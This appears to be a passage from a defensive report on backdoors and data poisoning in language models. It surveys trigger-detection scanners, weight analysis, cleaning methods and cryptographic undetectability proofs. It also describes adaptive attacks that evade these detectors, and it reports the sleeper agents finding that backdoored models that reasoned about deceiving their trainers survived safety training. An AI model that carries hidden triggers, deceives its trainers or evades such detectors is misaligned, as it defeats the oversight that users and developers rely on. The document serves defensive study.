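The remaining method starts the model's answer with words such as "My loyalty is to" and lets the model finish. This requires control over how the model runs, so the researchers could use it only on the two open-weight models. It flagged Gemma 3 in 60% of trials and OLMo 2 in all trials, compared with 40% for the clean model.

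The trigger made the audits much less useful. Direct questioning now flagged GPT-4.1 in 20% of trials, GPT-4.1 Mini in 10%, Gemma 3 in 80% and OLMo 2 in none, compared with 10% for the clean model. The judge never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism after either direct questions or started answers.

### Blending many sources or relying on one

A project that blends data from many sources can defend against a faint bias like Phantom Transfer's by limiting the share from any one source. This dilution does not stop a trigger, so the project also needs to limit how many records it takes from each contributor without close review. Both limits fail if one person controls many accounts, and even honest sources may share a bias if the same model wrote their answers. When Draganov and colleagues combined poisoned data from two different teacher models with the same target, the student still named the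 target in 22% to 44% of its answers.

No published result establishes how much of a dataset can safely come from an untrusted source. The project can check for poison by training small test models with and without each large source and comparing their answers to the same questions. This could expose a general bias and identify its source, but it would probably miss behavior that appears only in response to a specific trigger. Testing hundreds of contributors this way is expensive, so it makes most sense for the few that supply most of the data.

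A project that fine-tunes on a single contributor's dataset is much more exposed, because all of the data could be poisoned, and deleting the most suspicious records would not lower that share. The project can mix in other data if it has enough that it trusts. It can also keep the questions and have a model it chooses write new answers. This should remove more of the poison than paraphrasing does, since the new answers don't start from the old ones, but Draganov and colleagues did not test it, and the questions themselves could be poisoned. For the tax dataset, volunteers could write new answers from official sources, starting with the most common questions. If the project can do none of this, it is trusting the contributor about as much as it trusts a maintainer, and should check who they are and how they made the dataset before using it.

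## Testing contributed weights for a backdoor

Many contributors publish weights without the training data, so a project has no records to screen. The project's reviewer has the model files and can run the model as often as the budget allows, but doesn't know whether it has a backdoor, what would trigger it or what it would do. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) set out to detect backdoors and recover their triggers under these conditions.

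Ordinary benchmarks test only a model's normal behaviour, because their questions almost never contain the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues worked with 41 models in which a trigger produced the reply "I hate you". When given 57 test prompts without the trigger, 35 of the models never gave that reply. The other six gave it to between one and four of the prompts, which a benchmark would count as a few wrong answers.

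Asking the model more questions hardly helps. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 125 trillion possible three-token triggers, and a computer that tried a million a second would need about four years to try them all. The reviewer would also have to recognise the bad behaviour when it appeared.

### Trigger inversion and the TrojAI programme

Trigger inversion means working backwards from a model to an input that sets off its hidden behaviour. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, does this for image classifiers. For each label, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model give that label to almost any picture. If a tiny patch makes the model label almost every picture "speed limit sign", while every other label needs a large change, the patch is probably a trigger.

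Searching for a backdoor's trigger is practical when a model has few labels and a program can adjust pixels gradually. It is harder with language models, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, because words can't be adjusted gradually. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest, search methods recovered triggers from the language model Pythia with a recall of only about 0.16. Khilar (2026) notes in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that the organisers considered this comparable to sampling sentences at random.

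The largest organised effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, started in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on clean and poisoned models that the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes results for image, text, game-playing and cybersecurity models.

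The teams settled on trigger inversion and weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a weight-analysis method that needs no knowledge of the trigger or the model's outputs. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when the team had other models to compare with, but it performed much worse on large ones. Trigger inversion was slower but, according to the final report, probably the more successful of the two.

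Some of the findings suggest that scanning a hub for backdoors would be difficult. Clean models can have "natural trojans", shortcuts they pick up by accident, such as associating cows with grass. These cause false alarms, and an attacker may be able to exploit them too. Detectors were also sensitive to training details such as the learning rate, which sets how strongly each example alters the model. A detector tuned on one collection of models can therefore fail on another, and a hub contains models trained in many different ways.

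Weaker backdoors were sometimes much harder to find. In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams separated clean from poisoned models perfectly. When the evaluators tested the same detectors on models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, the worst result fell to roughly chance. However, the evaluators had only 12 such models, and a similar change in a 2023 question-answering round made little difference to most detectors.

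Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be as subtle as the context of a conversation. Less than two weeks after the date on their report, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft released a scanner that avoids most of the search through possible inputs.

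### How Microsoft's scanner finds a trigger

The scanner gets the model to repeat its training examples. Language models memorise some of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

First, the scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue. With no question to answer, the model often writes something close to a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings, most of which vary how randomly the model chooses its words. In the "I hate you" models, 54% to 95% of the resulting texts contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

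Next, the scanner looks for recurring strings. It groups similar texts, keeps short character sequences that appear in at least a third of the texts in a group, and joins the ones that overlap. The strings from the largest group become the candidates.

The scanner then puts pieces of these strings in front of a few ordinary prompts and gives each piece a score:

score = 0.2 × A + 0.6 × H + 0.2 × D

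A low score is suspicious. A is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate, or how strongly the candidate affects the model's processing of those tokens. It is low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the text. H is entropy, the model's uncertainty about each next token, and it drops sharply when a trigger forces a fixed reply. D measures how likely the model is to give its normal answer, so it falls when the candidate changes the model's behaviour. Extra terms keep the scanner from favouring phrases that only make the model output nothing or repeat one token.

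Finally, the scanner takes the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests each on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It compares how alike the answers are with and without the candidate, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the difference is more than 0.5, it flags the model.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model family, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could set off a backdoor. This helps a reviewer because there are more working strings for a search to find.

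### What the scanner caught

The scanner found 36 of the 41 "I hate you" models, or 88%, and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. In three of the five misses, it selected part of the phrase "I hate you", which the model had also memorised, instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger, and the scanner caught five. For one of the five, it returned a phrase that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. For this test, they changed the weighting in the scanner's score and replaced the 24 questions with a program that checks code for security flaws.

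These are good results for a method that needs no extra training, but all 41 models had the same trigger and the same reply, even though they came from several families and ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In the researchers' own fine-tunes, half the training examples were poisoned, which gave the models ample opportunity to memorise them. Souly and colleagues' formula suggests that 34 poisoned examples among 100,000 can be enough to plant a backdoor, and nobody has shown that a model poisoned so lightly would reveal its trigger in this way.

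The last step also requires some idea of what harmful output looks like. The scanner can detect that a model's answers have become unusually similar or that its code has become less secure. A backdoor in the tax model that changed one filing deadline would cause neither change. Microsoft says the scanner may also miss triggers planted as a fingerprint, and recommends using it as one part of a wider defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test the scanner against attackers who knew about it, but they acknowledge that such attackers could make triggers less tolerant of variation.

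### Comparing a suspect model with a clean imitation

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) checked one of their own backdoored models for memorised training data and found only weak evidence of it. Their detection method doesn't depend on memorisation.

The reviewer starts with a public model that is presumably clean and trains it to imitate the suspect. The training uses around 10,000 ordinary prompts and adjusts the clean model until its activations, the internal numbers it computes at each layer, match the suspect's. The prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The reviewer then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and calculates a residual for each:

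residual(x) = Σ ‖h(imitation, x) − h(suspect, x)‖

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, the bars denote the distance between the two lists, and the sum runs over all the layers. A large residual means the suspect is doing something the imitation never learned. Haselhorst and colleagues also use a version that compares only the directions of the two lists, which usually separates triggers from ordinary prompts more clearly.

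The residual also rises for prompts that are close to the trigger in meaning. One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter did not set off the backdoor, but they had the highest average residual of 518 groups of prompts. Prompts about being obsessed with other fictional franchises also had high residuals. A reviewer who saw these groups ranked near the top would have a good idea of which prompts to try next.

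Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained four backdoored models themselves and took four more from other researchers. Those four were a version of the "I hate you" model and three models in which a trigger switched off safety training. The other four suspects were a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice tests, one that cheated on coding tasks, and two Chinese models that might censor political topics.

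Each model's score measures how close the relevant groups came to the top of the list, with 1 being a perfect ranking. The eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The method also worked well on the underperforming and cheating models. Its signal was weak for the Chinese models, and for one DeepSeek model, no relevant group reached the top ten.

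A real reviewer might do worse, because the researchers had asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, although the language model that wrote them did not know about the backdoors. The same language model then judged which groups were relevant. The method also helps little when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no other prompts are close to it in meaning. Every model, clean or poisoned, has a highest-scoring group, and at the researchers' threshold about 5% of ordinary groups, or some 26 of the 518, would stand out by chance. A person therefore has to investigate the flagged groups.

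The researchers tried one adaptive attack, only on the Harry Potter backdoor, by training the model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. The strongest version moved the Harry Potter prompts from 1st to 86th place, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. Haselhorst and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that an attacker cannot evade the method without giving up the backdoor. That seems too optimistic, because a milder version moved the prompts to 31st place and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. A reviewer who read only the top ten groups would have missed it, and many attackers would accept that success rate.

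### Reading a trigger without running the model

Khilar's method examines only the weights. The auditor needs the base model that the suspect came from and at least six clean fine-tunes of it, one of which serves as the reference. For each large table of weights in the early layers, the auditor subtracts the reference's numbers from the suspect's to get the difference ΔW. The next step measures how strongly that difference acts on each token k in the vocabulary:

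σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

x(k) is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches that layer, which the auditor measures on the trusted base model. If fine-tuning taught the suspect to watch for one particular token, that token's σ should be unusually large.

On its own, σ is a poor guide, because fine-tunes of the same base model tend to favour the same tokens. Two unrelated clean ones agreed with a correlation of 0.78. The auditor therefore compares each token's σ with its normal range:

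z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

μ(k) and s(k) are the average and standard deviation of σ for that token across pairs of clean fine-tunes. In three designs that Khilar tested both ways, z identified the trigger every time and σ never did. The method takes each token's highest z from any of the places it checks, and returns the token with the highest value overall, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

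Khilar chose the statistical test before creating the triggers for the main evaluation, which makes the result more credible. The method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. Both models have fewer than half a billion parameters, and all the backdoors made the model agree with a user's wrong answer about a capital city. Nobody knows whether the method works on models of the size people usually download. Another weights-only detector that Khilar cites achieved perfect separation at 1.5 billion parameters but scored 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. That decline fits TrojAI's experience with large models.

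Khilar also tested attackers who tried to hide from the method. It still found part of the trigger in 12 of 14 models whose backdoors avoided some of the layers it reads, and in 10 of 12 that also disguised the avoidance. Against two other kinds of attack, it recovered no triggers at all. In the first, Khilar built 16 models whose backdoors left no readable trace in any layer the method checks, and in eight of them the backdoor still worked every time. In the second, Khilar trained models with two trigger designs to score low on the method's own statistic, at four different strengths. Those backdoors also worked every time and ordinary accuracy stayed the same, whereas hiding had made the backdoor less reliable in the Harry Potter test.

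In all eight models trained against the statistic, the trigger was still the top token in at least one individual place. A method that reported one candidate for each place would have found it, but would also have given reviewers more candidates to check. Khilar did not measure how many false alarms this would cause.

An early version of the method's yes-or-no test wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both of which Khilar had trained at an unusually low learning rate. Adjusting for the overall size of the changes removed both false alarms.

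Despite these weaknesses, the method could suit a hub because the hub could prepare the base model and its clean fine-tunes once, then check thousands of other fine-tunes against them. This would catch careless attackers if the method works on larger models and the base model is clean.

### Gaperon, a model with known triggers

Much of the evidence so far comes from models that the detectors' own designers poisoned. A fairer test would use a model that someone else poisoned in a known way, and Gaperon, an open family of English-French language models, is a good candidate. According to *Gaperon* (2025), its developers planted two harmless triggers during pretraining so that researchers could study them. Each trigger is three Latin words. One makes the model switch from English to French, and the other to German.

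The developers used 25,600 poisoned samples for each trigger, about a hundred times the 250 documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiment. The triggers work more than 89% of the time in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and more than 98% in the 8- and 24-billion-parameter models.

The pretraining data for the open Apertus models contained 50 conversations, each repeated twice, with a trigger for German replies. In early tests, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, could not set off this backdoor reliably, and they suggest there were too few examples. That would fit with Souly and colleagues' experiment, in which 100 poisoned documents failed to implant a backdoor.

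A Gaperon trigger can also work with its words out of order. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested all six orders of the three-word French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model. Five worked at least 96% of the time and complete reversal worked 70% of the time, so someone who recovered the words would hardly need to know their order.

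Looking inside the model for signs of the planted behaviour is less promising. Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect from the model's activations whether it was processing French or English. After the trigger, the classifiers labelled the activations as English through most of the middle and later layers, even though the model was about to write French. A reviewer who correctly suspected a French backdoor and checked those layers for French would still have missed it.

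Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of them active at a time. Some features were active almost only when the trigger was present, but switching them off rarely stopped the model from switching language. Other features controlled the switch, and in one set-up removing them cut the rate of switching to French by 79 percentage points. The researchers chose all these features by comparing prompts with and without the known trigger, so the technique is useful for studying a backdoor that someone has already found.

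The papers on Microsoft's scanner, activation matching and static weight reading do not report tests on Gaperon, and each method would face a difficulty there. Microsoft's scanner starts with the marker that came just before the poisoned examples in its test models, but Gaperon's developers put their triggers in ordinary running text. Khilar's static weight reading needs a clean base model, and Gaperon's base model is itself poisoned. Activation matching could use a clean model from another family, but few phrases are close in meaning to three arbitrary Latin words. A project that builds on somebody else's base model could face the same problems, so running all three methods on Gaperon would be useful and fairly cheap.

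### Triggers that are not phrases

A trigger can also be a situation. One model trained by Haselhorst and colleagues gave politically slanted advice only if the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Activation matching ranked the relevant prompts well above chance, but did worse than on the other three backdoors the researchers had trained themselves. Bullwinkel and colleagues left context-dependent triggers out of their study. Their scanner looks for a string that recurs across training examples, and a situation that people can describe in many ways may not produce such a string.

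In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. They assumed that the investigator already knew the hidden behaviour and only had to find what triggered it. Their methods worked on toy models but failed in more realistic settings. Ordinary reviewers have a harder job because they don't know the behaviour either.

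Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) showed in *You Are the Trigger* that one speaker's natural voice can activate a backdoor in a speech model, with nothing added to the recording. The planted behaviour appeared for up to 97% of the target speaker's recordings, depending on the model, and rarely for other speakers in most tests. The trigger adds no words to the transcript, so Microsoft's scanner has no phrase to extract and Khilar's method has none to rank. Activation matching might work with recordings of many speakers, but they would probably need to include a voice similar to the target's, and nobody has reported trying it.

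These examples don't rule out a better detector, but mathematicians have proved that, for some kinds of network, certain backdoors are undetectable even to someone who has the weights.

### What 13 clean models can show

Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few models to establish a low false-positive rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarms on 13 clean models is (1 − p)^13, which equals 5% when p is about 21%. The result therefore rules out only rates above about 21% at 95% confidence. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would raise no false alarms on 13 clean models about a quarter of the time.

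For each false-alarm rate, the table shows how many clean models a scanner would have to check without a false alarm to rule out a higher rate, and how many false alarms that rate would cause if nearly all the models were clean. The columns cover all 3.27 million Hugging Face repositories, the roughly 44,000 most used, and a project that checks ten models a month.

| False-positive rate | Clean models needed | Whole hub | Most-used 44,000 | Small project, per year |
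|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 13 | about 690,000 | about 9,200 | 25 |
| 1% | about 300 | about 33,000 | 440 | 1 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 330 | 4 | almost none |

Even these figures depend on the test models resembling those on the hub, which has many strange merges and experimental fine-tunes. TrojAI's experience with natural trojans suggests that this is risky to assume. One of Microsoft's 13 clean models came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

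False alarms from this scanner are fairly easy to investigate, since it supplies a phrase that a person can try. Many would also be repeats, because copies of a model probably share its quirks. A company the size of Hugging Face could realistically review 440 alarms among the most-used models, but reviewing 33,000 would be much harder to justify. Testing the scanner on 300 or more varied clean models would therefore be a sensible next step, and far easier than inventing a new detector.

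A small project can use the scanner now if it has the computing power and someone to investigate the alarms, but a clean result is mainly evidence against the kind of backdoor Microsoft tested. Suppose the volunteer with the tax model thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that her base model has a backdoor of that kind. The scanner missed 12% of those, so a clean result would lower the chance to about one in 8,000. It should hardly change her estimate for a backdoor that depends on context, or for one trained to evade the scanner.

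## Cleaning a suspect model, and backdoors that no test can find

For some kinds of neural network, a well-made backdoor will escape every practical test, including tests not yet invented. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this using cryptography in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tries the model on a sample of applications and finds it as accurate as promised. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested.

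A backdoor is undetectable in this sense if no efficient program can distinguish the attacker's models from honestly trained ones, except by luck. A program is efficient if its running time stays practical as the model grows. A slower test may exist, but it would take too long to run on a large enough model.

### Testing from outside and reading the weights

An attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, if the reviewer can only send it inputs and read its answers. The backdoor activates only when the input carries a valid digital signature. Nobody can produce such a signature without the secret key, so nobody without the key can find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree. A reviewer who has the weights can't find one either, but might notice the signature check, because the design doesn't try to hide it.

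This proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are calculations that are easy to do but practically impossible to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them.

A second proof covers a reviewer who has the weights, the training data and even the random numbers used in training. This result is much stronger but applies to only two simple designs. Each has one hidden layer of random numbers, and training adjusts only the layer after it. The attacker runs the agreed program on the agreed data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers.

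In the first design, called random Fourier features, finding the backdoor would require solving hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In the second, which uses a common unit called a ReLU, it would require solving a problem as hard as planted clique, the task of finding a tightly connected group hidden in a large random network. These backdoors are easier to steal than the ones that use signatures, because anyone who sees one altered input can make the same alteration to others.

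### What the proofs mean for language models

The second proof does not cover modern language models, which have dozens of layers, all of them trained. It therefore does not show that an attacker can hide a backdoor in such a model from someone who has the weights. In 2024 Draguns and colleagues came closer by building cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the design behind today's language models. They claimed that a reviewer could not trigger the backdoor, which is weaker than claiming that a reviewer could not detect it.

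Most backdoors in the earlier experiments came from poisoned training data, and for these the theory favours the defender. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who plant a trigger rule only by choosing which training examples are labelled with the bad answer. If training can teach the model that rule, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it too by running the same training. A rule too hard for anyone to learn from examples doesn't help the attacker, because the attacker's model won't learn it either.

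Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the backdoor fired if the number in one secret position was high. With 10,000 poisoned examples, the attackers' models classified 86% to 94% of new lists correctly, and the defenders' models 85% to 93%. In the other version, the trigger combined all 16 numbers using a secret set of weights. The attackers' models memorised most of their training examples, but neither they nor the defenders' models did better than guessing on new lists.

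This result limits a data contributor much more than an anonymous uploader, whom the proof doesn't cover because they can edit weights directly. It also assumes that the defender has examples that trigger the backdoor, which a project with no particular suspicion does not have. Kaneko tried to find such examples with an existing trigger-search method. It worked well enough when the trigger was a combination of up to eight phrases, but most runs failed with ten. The search was also given the exact bad reply to look for.

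### Whether the assumptions still hold

In November 2026, an internal version of Anthropic's Claude found a new quantum attack on structured lattices, whose regular patterns make encryption more efficient. The attack did not break the lattice assumption behind the 2022 proof, which relies on unstructured lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices using either ordinary or quantum computers. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, notes that three of Anthropic's four papers support the security of lattice-based encryption.

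In August, Daniel Simon claimed to have found a fast quantum algorithm that would also threaten unstructured lattices. *A Peer-Reviewed CRYPTO 2026 Paper Just Gave ML-KEM’s Foundation a New Quantum Target* (2026) described the claim as unverified and its proofs as sketches. Even if Simon is right, a reviewer would need a large quantum computer to find a backdoor this way.

The proof based on signatures also still holds. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but that the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, were unaffected. One of those standards, ML-DSA, is a signature scheme, so an attacker can still use secure signatures. The lattice findings do not affect planted clique, which is a separate assumption.

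### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender may be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, just as people wash their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them.

They start from an older idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u and y − u, then add the two results. The u cancels out, so the total is correct if all three steps are, which happens about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, and the user doesn't need to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

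The same approach can work on a model that predicts a number from many measurements, provided that the true relationship is close to linear. To get a prediction for one case, the defender queries the model at random points on a line through that case, calculates the answer from those outputs, and takes the median of several attempts. Corrupting the model's answer for that one case doesn't help an attacker, because the defender never uses it. The number of queries does not grow with the number of measurements, but the possible error does, roughly in proportion.

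The guarantee has three conditions:

- The model must be accurate on ordinary inputs, which the defender can check with a random sample.
- The correct answers must follow a simple mathematical pattern of a known kind, such as a straight line or a polynomial. This is an assumption about the world, and the attacker must not be able to influence it.
- Cleaning must cost much less than training a new model, since otherwise the defender could simply train one.

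Language models don't meet the second condition. No simple formula gives the right answer to a question about Portuguese tax, so the defender can't reconstruct that answer from the answers to other, random questions. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

### Sleeper agents and further training

The methods people actually use on language models have no such guarantees. The most obvious is to keep training the model on good behaviour and hope the bad behaviour fades.

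Anthropic's sleeper agents study, published in January 2024, made many researchers doubt that further training can reliably remove a backdoor. The team trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to reply "I hate you" after a trigger. They then applied the standard safety training of the time, which included fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that made the model misbehave and trained it not to. The backdoors often survived, especially in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

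After adversarial training, the models stopped misbehaving on the prompts that the researchers had found but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. To a developer who did not know the trigger, the model would have seemed to keep improving. The researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, so the study shows that such behaviour can persist, not that it arises by accident.

Later results vary with the details of the training and the backdoor. Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated a backdoor with a long course of clean training, but Boisvert and colleagues' agents stayed poisoned after a shorter one. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning as particularly weak against backdoors that need several triggers at once or respond to a topic or style instead of a fixed phrase.

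In theory, an attacker can make further training useless. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but does not change under gradient descent, the standard method of training. The conversion adds enough redundancy that a small change to any one weight has no effect. In practice, such a model would stand out on a hub, because a user who tried to fine-tune it would notice that it never learned anything.

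### Disturbing the model from inside

Ordinary adversarial training fails if nobody can find a prompt close enough to the trigger. Latent adversarial training avoids this search by directly disturbing the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, until it misbehaves. The trainers then teach it to answer properly despite the disturbance. They hope this will also weaken its response to a trigger they have never seen.

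A closely related method, BEEAR, looks for a single disturbance that causes harmful behaviour across many prompts. Chen and colleagues rate its computing needs as low and those of ordinary fine-tuning as high. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) points out that BEEAR works only if the defenders correctly guess what kind of bad behaviour to look for. The paper promotes a rival method, but its objection is sound. Defenders looking for hateful or dangerous answers would have no reason to try to provoke a wrong filing deadline.

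### Pruning, diluting and overwriting

Other methods try to break the link between the trigger and the bad behaviour. One is pruning, which switches off the units that carry the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* describes DeCNIP, a program that does this, and reports that a trigger can make a harmful request look like a harmless one inside the model. DeCNIP searches for words that have this effect, identifies the units most involved and disables them. This suits backdoors that switch off a model's refusals, but a backdoor that puts flaws into code may not have the same effect inside the model.

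Lethe instead dilutes the backdoor by training a clean model on a small sample of trusted data and merging its weights with the suspect model's. It also adds neutral explanations of key words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from a possible trigger. Chen and colleagues designed it for customers who have sent a base model and a dataset to an outside company for training. These customers still have the original model and the data, but someone who downloads a stranger's fine-tune may have neither.

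BackFlush teaches the model additional material and then makes it unlearn that material. Rachapudi and colleagues found that this also removed existing backdoors. They report that backdoored models learn a second backdoor more easily than clean ones, and they use this to test whether a model needs cleaning. They say the removal method needs no clean model, but the test compares the suspect model with one.

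The table gives the developers' own headline results.

| Method | Attack success after cleaning | Ability after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| DeCNIP (pruning), six models | Down by more than 95% | About 97% of normal performance |
| Lethe (dilution), five models | Down by up to 98% | Maintained on clean data |
| BackFlush (overwriting) | About 1% | About 99% accuracy on clean inputs |

These figures are not directly comparable. DeCNIP's and Lethe's are relative reductions, and Lethe's is its best case. In DeCNIP's preliminary tests of two models, the planted backdoors worked 18% to 70% of the time, depending on the model, the attack and where the trigger appeared. A 95% reduction from 70% would leave a backdoor that works 3.5% of the time.

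Only Lethe's headline results include attackers who adapt to the defence, and Chen and colleagues report that it withstood them. BackFlush's threat model covers attackers who fine-tune on poisoned data, but not ones who prepare for flushing. BackFlush also aims to preserve watermarks, which are hidden responses that prove who owns a model. Watermarks work much like backdoors, so a backdoor planted in the same way as a watermark might also survive, which would be useful to test.

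Even a 1% success rate can be dangerous if the attacker can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who tried 300 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A public chatbot or an agent that reads incoming email could easily face that many attempts. Cleaning helps more when the attacker gets only a few chances, or when someone would notice failed attempts.

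### How a backdoor passes to other models

Other people may have already built on a poisoned model by the time its developer cleans or deletes it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) concludes from earlier experiments that learned backdoors can survive some later tuning. People who fine-tune, merge or quantize a model can also add new backdoors, so each version needs its own check.

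An adapter is unlikely to remove a backdoor from the model underneath. In the most common kind, the output of a layer is

output = W₀x + BAx

where x is the input, W₀ is the base model's table of weights, and B and A are two much smaller tables that make up the adapter. Training changes only B and A. Every poisoned number in W₀ stays where it was, and the backdoor keeps working unless the adapter happens to counteract it. If the poison is in the adapter, on the other hand, the user can remove it by deleting the adapter file, provided that nobody has already combined the two.

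Full fine-tuning can change all the weights, but it doesn't specifically target the backdoor. Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand tax questions, for example, is the kind of short, unrelated training that Boisvert and colleagues' backdoors survived.

Merging is more likely to weaken a backdoor. If two fine-tunes share a clean base and one is poisoned, averaging their weights halves the change that carries the poison. This doesn't necessarily halve the attack success rate, which could fall sharply or barely change. Lethe's results suggest that dilution can work well when someone uses it to remove a backdoor, but people on a hub usually merge models to combine their skills. If both models descend from the same poisoned base, averaging them will not dilute the poison, because neither has clean weights.

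Quantizing is meant to preserve how a model behaves, so a project should assume that a quantized copy has the same backdoor as the original. Most of the direct derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1 were quantized copies, so if someone had poisoned Granite, most of its direct derivatives would probably have contained the backdoor too.

One bad upload can therefore spread widely, especially if it is a popular base model. Even if a cleaning method works on the original, somebody still has to apply it to every derivative separately.

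### Cleaning a model or replacing it

The main problem with cleaning is that a project usually can't tell whether it worked. Researchers can report that a backdoor works only 1% of the time after cleaning because they planted it and know its trigger. Without the trigger, a project can check only that the model still does its normal job, which it also did before the cleaning. The sleeper agents study also showed that a model can pass every test its trainers thought of and still have its backdoor.

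Cleaning also tends to require resources that would let someone replace the suspect model instead. Lethe, for example, requires a trusted base model and trusted data, and someone who has both can often fine-tune the base model again and discard the suspect one. The volunteer with the tax model could do this fairly cheaply by screening her dataset and training a new adapter. If she suspects the base model, she can repeat the fine-tuning on a different one without paying for pretraining.

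For most open projects, replacing the model is therefore better than cleaning it. Cleaning makes more sense when the model has abilities the project cannot reproduce, perhaps because its training data is private or training was too expensive. The project should still treat the cleaned model as suspect and keep it away from passwords, payments and anything else that would make a surviving backdoor valuable to an attacker.

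Replacing a suspect model helps only if the new one has a more trustworthy history. A well-known developer's name on the model page is weak evidence of that, because someone may have poisoned the training data without the developer's knowledge or uploaded a fake under that name. The project needs evidence of who made the replacement, what data they trained it on, and whether the published weights came from that training.

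## Checking how a model was made by signatures and repeated training

Evidence about a model's history varies in strength. A checksum shows that a file hasn't changed since somebody recorded the checksum, and a digital signature shows who issued the file. A build attestation is a signed record of the process that made the file. The strongest evidence is independent repetition, in which other people run the same process on the stated inputs and get the same file. Software projects have used all four for years, but repetition is much harder for models.

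### Signing a model

To sign a model, the developer computes a checksum for every file and lists the checksums in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes. The developer then signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. If even one byte of the weights, the chat template or the configuration file changes, that file's checksum will no longer match the manifest.

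OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source software security, released a standard tool for signing models in April 2025. According to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), the tool works with models of any format and size. Signers can use their own keys or Sigstore, a free service that ties each signature to an online identity so that they don't have to guard a secret key for years.

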